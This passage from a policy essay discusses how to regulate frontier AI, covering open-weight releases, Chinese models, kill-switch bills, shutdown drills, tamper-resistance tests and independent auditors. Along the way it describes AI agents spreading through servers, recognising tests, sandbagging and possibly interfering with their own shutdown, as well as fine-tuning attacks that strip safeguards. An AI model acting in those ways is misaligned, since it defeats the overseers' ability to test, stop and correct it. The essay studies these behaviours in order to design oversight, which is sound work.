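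Supporters wanted the duty for exactly those releases. People still disagreed about how soon open-weight models would become that dangerous, and whether a cautious company's lawyers would also advise against publishing models that were fairly safe. The second concern is hard to dismiss because "unreasonable risk" has no numerical threshold and the penalties for a mistake could have been large.

A duty that stops publication may also raise a constitutional problem that a shutdown duty doesn't. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. In other areas of free speech law, these include short deadlines for officials and prompt access to a judge. They would be useful here even if courts decided that weights are not speech,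 because an indefinite wait for permission to publish is in effect a refusal.

### When the developer is in China

The 2024 dispute was largely about an American company, Meta. By September 2026, most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking.

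If the United States restricted only its own developers, a criminal could use a Chinese model that is a few months behind. That delay has some value, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before open models catch up. But a duty on American developers can't keep an ability from criminals for long once Chinese companies publish models that have it.

It would also be harder to decide what reasonable care requires of an American developer. Suppose its new model helps with an attack, and a Chinese model already offers the same help for free. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, but "elsewhere" did not include other covered models, according to the text collected by AGORA. If the Chinese model was above the bill's thresholds, the American developer could not have used that exclusion. It might still have argued that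 its release did not cause the harm, since the attacker could have used the Chinese model instead. This argument is reasonable in a single case, but if every developer could rely on it, each could release a model as dangerous as the worst one already available without being responsible for the harm.

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 started a debate in Silicon Valley over banning Chinese open models, whose use overseas is growing (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). The Trump administration was reportedly reviving a plan for such a ban, but downloadable weights could make it nearly impossible to enforce (Uko, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*). *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a reposted commentary, argues that developers elsewhere would keep using the models, so a ban would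 put American researchers at a disadvantage and leave the cybersecurity threat in place.

The objection is strong on safety grounds, because American companies would obey a ban that criminals would ignore. Under a ban, Hugging Face could not lawfully have used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack, while an attacker would have had little trouble finding a copy.

Washington had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models by mid-October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mixture of procurement bans, technical measures to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and support for American open-weight developers. The government had also not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need special permission to receive American exports. A listing would mainly restrict what Americans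 could send to Moonshot, and would not remove copies of Kimi K3 that people had already downloaded.

Export controls can still affect a model before its release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control once they publish the weights. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has alleged that Moonshot violated export controls by developing Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips. Chip controls might slow the development of the next Chinese model, but they don't require its developer to test what happens when someone removes the safeguards.

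Some Americans would rather compete with Chinese open models. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbor for open weights, which would protect companies from liability if they meet conditions set in advance. This could relieve the uncertainty that worried open-weight developers in 2024. Lawmakers could make a test of the model with its safeguards removed one of the conditions; without any such condition, the safe harbor would simply exempt whoever published the weights.

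EU law partly settles who is responsible when the developer is foreign. Its duties apply to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and a foreign provider must appoint a representative in the EU. Uploading a model to a public repository counts as putting it on the market, even if another company runs the repository. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's distribution and use, but another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company becomes the provider. This makes a company within reach of EU law responsible for the commercial product, although a small software firm may find it hard to assess a model it didn't train.

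### What the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Lieu has said that his bill would not affect open-weight models, but its text contains no exemption for them. Most fall outside the bill only because of its hosting test and $500 million revenue test, so whether it covers a model depends on who hosts the model and how they divide their business. The cases below assume a model that meets the bill's training-cost threshold.

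| Company | Would the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| A developer publishes weights and offers no hosted service | Probably not, unless a download counts as a "similar mechanism" and revenue is high enough |
| A developer publishes weights and earns $600 million from its own hosted version | Yes |
| Ten unrelated cloud companies each earn $100 million from hosting the same published model | No, although the model brings in $1 billion in total |
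| An American firm builds an online product on a Chinese model and earns $600 million from it | Probably |
| A university hosts a model for academic use only | No |

The bill calculates training costs at American cloud prices, so cheaper electricity or engineers would not exempt a Chinese developer. The revenue test matters much more because it can exempt the hosts as well as the developer, as the example of the ten cloud companies shows.

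For a company that both hosts and publishes a model, the wording creates the opposite problem, because it could be read to cover copies the company doesn't control. SB 1047 limited full shutdown to copies "controlled by a developer", but the AI Kill Switch Act has no such phrase. It requires a covered company to be able to stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity" and to shut that technology down. A court would probably read this as meaning the company's own copies, since no company can shut down copies it doesn't control. But a cautious company might stop publishing weights to avoid a legal dispute. Congress could settle this by adding SB 1047's phrase about control, which would also bring the text closer to Lieu's description.

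### Who can still act after release

Once the weights are public, hosts are the most useful companies to regulate. An American cloud company hosting Kimi K3 for customers can switch off its copies, filter dangerous requests and suspend accounts, even though Moonshot trained the model and published it from Beijing. A shutdown duty on hosts would therefore reach some copies of foreign models that no duty on their developers could reach.

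Current state laws place few duties on anyone but developers. CSIS found that SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to model developers, and that Illinois's law covers only developers and outside evaluators. New York's legislators removed a provision from the RAISE Act that would also have covered models distilled from larger ones if the computation cost at least $5 million. CSIS links that provision to concern about the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. According to CSIS, European lawmakers never seriously considered extending duties to companies that supply computing power.

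SB 1047's duty on computing clusters came closest to covering hosts, because it required operators to be able to shut down a customer's machines no matter who had developed the model. But it applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model, which is far more than a criminal group would need to run a model stripped of its safeguards on a few rented machines. Lawmakers could extend the duty to smaller customers without asking cloud companies to inspect everyone's work. The companies would only have to know who their customers are and be able to cut them off after a credible report. The duty would still not cover someone who runs the model on their own hardware.

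## How could a regulator specify and verify the two measures?

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". An inspector testing this might have found that a company closed its public service in four minutes, while a fine-tuned version on a cloud partner's machines kept answering for two more hours and an old checkpoint stayed on a disk where 200 employees could load it. The inspector could not have told from the bill whether the company had passed.

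### From words to measurements

A requirement to shut down a model "promptly" is hard to verify unless it defines when the clock starts and stops. OpenAI had its first warning on June 27. It halted its ExploitGym runs within about a day of the July 19–20 alert and found the last checkpoint nine days later. A regulator could have timed that shutdown at one day, nine days or a month, depending on which start and end points it used.

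The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act requires a company to take certain steps "as soon as practicable" after an emergency order. This wording gives a company with poor tools more time than a company with good ones.

"Full" and "controlled by" depend on which copies of a model count, especially those on other companies' machines. "Unsafe" and "reasonable" depend on judgments about danger that honest experts can disagree about. The table gives a measurable version of each term, with illustrative numbers.

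| Term | A measurable version | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Every copy on a current inventory stops, and staff lock every stored checkpoint | Copies nobody knew about, and programs an agent left on other people's computers |
| Promptly | 95% of copies stop within 5 minutes of a verified order, and all within 30 | Any delay before someone gives the order |
| Controlled by | The developer can stop the copy itself or has a contractual right to have it stopped | Copies the developer licensed without keeping such a right |
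| Unsafe | The modification raises a score on a specified dangerous task by more than a set amount | Dangers for which nobody has written a test |
| Reasonable | The developer ran specified tests against a specified adversary budget and acted on the results | Precautions that a sensible company would have taken without being told |

A time limit should reflect how fast harm can spread. OpenAI's agents took under 13 hours to spread through its servers, so a 30-minute limit would have left a wide margin. The margin is much smaller if an agent can send out the model's weights, since copying 3 terabytes over a fast connection takes 40 minutes. A rule could therefore give a company one minute to cut a model's outgoing connections and longer to stop every copy.

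The wording "controlled by" leaves the gap that is easiest to exploit, because a developer could escape the duty by giving up its right to stop a customer's copy. A regulator could close this gap by requiring every private deployment contract to give the developer that right, which the license in Colgan and colleagues' scenario did not.

The words that trigger an emergency order have the same problem. On November 19, 2026, Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would let officials stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI points out that this phrase, like "emergency" in California's recommendations, is a standard of judgment, not a measurement. It suggests that companies list observable signs of danger in advance, such as a model acting outside its test environment. Officials could do the same, as long as they could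 still act on unlisted dangers.

### An inventory of copies

A developer can't reliably shut down model copies it has lost track of, so a shutdown rule should start with an inventory. For each copy, the developer would record the version of the weights, the machines it runs on, who operates them, who can stop it, and when someone last tested shutting it down. The inventory would have to include research copies, stored checkpoints, and customers' fine-tuned versions. It would also have to update automatically, because data center software starts and stops copies as demand changes.

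An auditor could estimate how many copies are missing from the developer's list by making a second list from other records, such as cloud bills, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two separate catches. Suppose the developer lists 200 copies and the auditor independently finds 50, of which 45 are on the developer's list. If the auditor's sample is typical, the developer has listed 90% of all copies, so there are about 222 in total and the developer has missed about 22.

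The estimate will be too low if both lists tend to miss the same copies. An agent that copied itself onto stolen computing power would probably appear on neither list.

### Unannounced drills

In a drill, the regulator would choose the model and the time, send an order through an agreed channel, and measure how long the shutdown took. Inspectors would then send test requests through every route they knew of, including the public service, cloud partners and the company's internal connections. If the company knew the date in advance, it could put its best engineers on duty and postpone risky software updates.

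Large systems need very reliable parts. Suppose a model runs at 40 sites and each site stops in time with probability 0.99. If the sites fail independently, the chance that all of them stop is:

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

In about a third of shutdowns, at least one site would keep running. For all 40 sites to stop with probability 0.99, each would need to stop with probability 0.99^(1/40) ≈ 0.99975, or fail about once in 4,000 attempts.

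Two separate mechanisms may be easier to build than one that is so reliable. If the developer's command and the data center operator's own cutoff each fail independently at a site 1% of the time, they will fail together once in 10,000 attempts, and all 40 sites will stop with probability 0.9999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.996. This is a good argument for SB 1047's separate duty on cluster operators. The benefit disappears if one fault can defeat both mechanisms, for example because both rely on an inventory that leaves out a site.

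Sites may also fail together. If all 40 receive the shutdown command from one control server that fails 1% of the time, and nothing else goes wrong, the chance that they all stop is 0.99 instead of 0.67, but none stops when the server fails. A regulator would need to know how failures are related, as well as how often they happen.

Drills provide less evidence than people might expect. If a switch fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent drills in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record:

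p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Thirty shutdown drills without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 10%. A switch that failed one time in 20 would still have a 21% chance of passing all 30. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 drills without a failure. At one drill a week, that would take almost six years, and the company would have replaced the model several times by then.

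Testing one site a day is faster, and the other sites can serve the tested site's customers. After a year without a failed test, the failure rate at each site would probably be below about 0.8%, assuming the sites are alike. But at 0.8%, all 40 sites would stop together only about 72% of the time. Single-site drills could also miss a fault that appears only when every site receives the order at once.

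A full drill is most practical before release, when no hospital or bank depends on the model. California's recommendations would already require a demonstration, so the state could schedule it before release and follow it with single-site drills. A developer could also shut down research prototypes completely at almost any time, with little effect on anyone outside the company.

A drill that starts with an order to halt a run doesn't test the decision to halt it, and that decision is what went wrong at OpenAI on June 27. Inspectors could sometimes plant a realistic alert and see whether staff halt the run. Too many false alerts might lead staff to dismiss real ones, so the company would need to tell them to treat every alert as real until the inspectors say otherwise.

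### What industrial safety adds

Feldgoise and colleagues point out that refineries and chemical plants also have emergency shutdown systems. Engineers rate these systems before an emergency. For safety systems that rarely have to act, the international standard IEC 61508 bases the rating on the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system won't work when needed. The last column of the table, which is not part of the standard, applies the drill formula to the highest failure probability that each level allows.

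| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Perfect drills needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | about 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | about 30,000 |

Refineries don't test an emergency valve 3,000 times to justify its rating. Engineers estimate the probability from the failure records of similar valves, sensors and relays, and then test the installed system at regular intervals. For a simple device whose hidden faults only a test can reveal, the estimate is roughly:

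probability of failure on demand ≈ faults per year × years between tests ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a fault can appear at any time between tests, so it goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. If a device develops one hidden fault every ten years, testing it once a year gives a failure probability of about 5%, and testing it monthly gives about 0.4%.

A shutdown system for AI might develop faults much more often, because engineers keep changing the software around it. With two hidden faults a year, the system would have about an 8% chance of failing when needed if it were tested monthly, about 2% if tested weekly, and about 0.3% if tested daily. A law that required one drill a year would be far too weak for such a system, even if the company performed well in the drill.

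The comparison has two limits. First, a valve wears out at a fairly predictable rate, but a software bug can affect every copy of a program from installation. IEC 61508 therefore sets requirements for how engineers design and check software, since failure records are of little use for a new program. Second, a model might interfere with its own shutdown, while the oil in a refinery doesn't act to keep a valve open. A failure rate measured with cooperative models is weak evidence of how often shutdown would fail with a model that interferes.

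A regulator could therefore set a target for ordinary failures and require a separate security test, in which skilled people try to disable the shutdown controls. The testers could use AI agents to help, starting with the access a model would have in normal operation.

### A legal test for modification

A test for tamper resistance has to include attempts to tamper with the model. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) show how much difference this makes in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from which researchers had tried to remove dangerous biology knowledge, using 11 kinds of attack. Five changed only the prompt, and six altered the model's weights or internal activity.

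They rated each version with a single score:

removal score = (drop in dangerous ability − drop in usefulness) ÷ (original dangerous ability − result from guessing)

A perfect removal scores 1, and the original model scores 0. The version with the highest score used circuit breaking. Its accuracy on the dangerous biology questions fell from 70% to 26%, about the same as guessing, while its usefulness fell from roughly 0.65 to 0.64. Its score is therefore (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.96. The last two rows of the table apply the same formula to the results after an attack, assuming the attack did not change the model's usefulness.

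| State of the model | Dangerous biology questions | Removal score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 0 |
| After removal | 26% | 0.96 |
| After removal and the best prompt attack | 28% | 0.91 |
| After removal and the best tampering attack | 66% | 0.07 |

A regulator who tested this version only with prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was almost gone. Each fine-tuning attack used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, so fine-tuning, the better test, would have required little data or compute.

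The formula subtracts lost usefulness because otherwise a developer could pass by submitting a model too damaged to help anyone. One TAR model stayed at 36% after the worst attack but scored only 0.09 even before that attack, largely because it could barely write fluently.

A legal test could follow these steps:

1. The regulator sets the adversary budget, including money, computing power, training data and skill.
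2. Testers measure the dangerous ability of the version the developer plans to release, with the tools a user would probably add.
3. Testers spend the budget on modifying the model and keep the most dangerous result that is still useful.
4. They measure the dangerous ability again, with the same tasks in the same format.
5. They compare both results with what the same adversary could do without the model.

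Suppose novices complete 20 of 100 laboratory planning tasks with a search engine, 45 with the best model already available for download, 22 with the released model, and 55 with a version of the released model that testers modified for $50,000. With the modified version, novices complete 33 more tasks than with the released model and 35 more than with a search engine, but only 10 more than with the best model they could already download. The regulator should publish both of the last two differences. The 10-task difference shows what this release would change, and the 35-task difference keeps a series of small increases from going unnoticed.

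The right test budget depends on the model. A $200 budget represents what a hobbyist might spend, while OpenAI assumed expert staff and millions of dollars when it tested gpt-oss-120b. The larger budget is more relevant for an open-weight model, because one capable group can share its modified version with everyone else. For a hosted model, testers could first attack the fine-tuning service with all its checks in place, then test the weights alone to show what a thief would gain.

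The regulator would also have to decide how much of the test to publish. If developers know the exact tasks, they can train a model to fail those tasks while it keeps the underlying ability. If everything is secret, outside researchers can't check whether the test is any good. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method, the budget and some sample tasks, and keep the remaining tasks private, some of which would be too dangerous to publish anyway.

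### What a pass would show

A model passes such a test when the attacks the testers tried have failed, but it may still be vulnerable to others. Che and colleagues explain that the worst behavior testers find shows only that the model can behave at least that badly. They note that there are vastly more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe, so nobody can try them all.

Repeating an attack during testing helps, but less than one might hope. Suppose an attack works 3% of the time. If a tester tried it 20 times, every attempt would fail more often than not, and the model would probably pass. Someone who downloaded the model and tried the attack 100 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

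Testers can also tamper with a model's weights to estimate what undiscovered prompts might reveal. In the biology experiments, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK's AI Security Institute then supplied a private attack that most of the research team hadn't seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65. Developers of closed models can use this method too, because they can tamper with the weights privately. But all the versions came from one small model, so regulators should not assume that the pattern holds for a frontier model.

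A pass also becomes less informative with time, because researchers may publish a better attack soon after the test and computing gets cheaper. Che and colleagues borrow the engineering principle of testing a system under more stress than it should meet in use, much as builders design for several times the expected load. Regulators could require a model to withstand attacks with ten times the budget of the adversary they are most worried about. If the cost of a given attack halved every year, that margin would last a little over three years, but a new attack method could eliminate it at once.

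A certificate should therefore give the date, the budget and the attacks used, and it should expire. The developer of a hosted model can repeat the test and withdraw the model if it fails. For an open-weight model, a failed retest can only be used to warn people and inform the next release.

### When a model recognizes the test

Many of these tests rely on observing a model's behavior, and some models can tell when they are being tested, as OpenAI's agents could in July. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass every behavioral test and still be dangerous in use. Similarly, a model that recognizes shutdown drills could let staff stop it during them but interfere with a real shutdown.

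Inspectors can make tests look more like ordinary work, or study records of the model's normal use. They can also tamper with the model, because further training can bring out an ability that it doesn't show when asked. Che and colleagues connect their methods to research on "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability. None of these methods guarantees that inspectors will find everything. For shutdown, a mechanism that doesn't depend on the model's behavior, such as one that stops the servers from outside, is the better solution.

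### Who would do the checking?

The cheapest way for a regulator to verify the measures is to ask the company. CSIS found that the final text of SB 53 makes outside audits optional and requires a developer only to disclose whether it used one. Self-reports can be valuable, since most of what the public knows about the July breach comes from OpenAI's account. But OpenAI published that account after another company had announced the attack, and a company has less reason to be as open about a failure that nobody else has noticed.

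An auditor who reads documents can find that a procedure is missing or that a drill never took place. This kind of audit is useful for checking whether a company follows its own safety framework, and it is much cheaper than repeating the company's tests. It is weak evidence that a shutdown switch works, because a well-written procedure may describe a system with an incomplete inventory. The audit would be much stronger if the auditor could choose a few claims and test them on the company's systems.

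Government inspectors can demand access and don't depend on the company for income. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, however, they would inspect only after an emergency order, when it is too late to find out that the switch is broken. They may also lack the money for technical work. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach used $400,000 worth of tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for. CAISI's total funding since 2024 would cover the token bills for about 75 such inquiries, with nothing left for salaries.

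Evaluators who work inside a company can see things that are never written down. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

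An embedded evaluator at OpenAI in June might have seen the first ExploitGym alert and questioned the decision to let the run continue. An annual auditor would probably have arrived months too late. The evaluator would have needed access to internal research as well as products, and a contact with the authority to act. Under a voluntary agreement, the company largely decides what evaluators can see and whom they can contact. Bureau of AI similarly argues that a review is external but not independent if reviewers see only what the company selects.

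*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would put independent examiners inside AI companies, as the federal government does at major banks and nuclear power plants. It also cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in contractors' factories to watch the work as it happens. According to Bureau of AI, the updated FRONTIER Act would guarantee embedded access for independent verification organizations.

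A regulator could limit the "soft pressure" on evaluators to stay on good terms with a company by rotating them between companies, paying them from a fee that all developers share, and protecting their right to report dangers directly to officials. The fee would also solve the problem seen in METR's inquiry, since no evaluator would depend on the company under investigation for computing power.

Finding enough qualified people with no ties to the industry would be harder. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, lists a writing group and an advisory group of experts on California's law. Since doing that work, one member has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third California's Office of Emergency Services. Such moves spread expertise, but they also mean that evaluators may hope to be hired by the companies they evaluate.

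California has started to write rules for this. The governor signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. A separate law, SB 813, covers the verification organizations. A state order sets deadlines for implementing both laws, the later one in December 2027. Until then, a regulator would have to rely on some mix of company reports, voluntary access and its own inspectors.

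### Fixed rules or reasonable care?

A fixed rule might require every copy of a model to stop within 30 minutes. Under a duty of reasonable care, the company would have to choose its own limit, and a court might later decide whether that limit was reasonable.

Companies can plan around a fixed rule, and an inspector can check a shutdown deadline with a clock. But officials have to choose the right number, and companies may do no more than the rule requires. If the law said that safeguards had to survive 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, developers would have little reason to make them last longer.

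A duty of care can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when the law passed. But a company may learn what the duty required only after a disaster, when a jury may think any missing precaution was obviously necessary. This uncertainty can also help a careless company, which can hire experts to testify that its choices were normal for the industry.

Ziosi calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 tries to manage this by letting companies design their own precautions and giving government bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. This approach produces evidence for later rules, but it sets no minimum standard that a company with poor precautions would have to meet.

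*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels for AI and the minimum safeguards that each level requires, much as they already do for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The agencies would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. The proposal argues that shared standards would also help courts decide liability. The comparison with laboratories is imperfect, because a model can move to a higher hazard level when someone gives it a new tool. Six months is also very little time to agree on tests that experts are still developing.

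Shutdown is better suited to fixed rules than safeguards against modification are, because the company controls the machines, an inspector can see whether they stop, and a time limit will mean the same thing for next year's model. Officials could start with a generous limit and tighten it as drills show what companies can do. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to reissue its shutdown rules every year, which would provide a regular opportunity to tighten the limit.

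Resistance to modification is harder to reduce to one number, because nobody knows which adversary budget a safeguard should withstand, and a hosted model faces different risks from a published one. The law could still require every developer to run the tamper test, give the results to the regulator, and explain its decision to release the model. A standard of reasonable care would then apply to the decision itself. Passing the test should count in the developer's favor but not be a complete defense, since the developer may know about a weakness that the test didn't cover.

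If someone discovers a new attack after release, the developer shouldn't be liable merely because it failed to predict the attack, but it should be if its own staff had warned that the safeguards were likely to fail. A dated record of the budget, the attacks and the results would help a court tell these cases apart.
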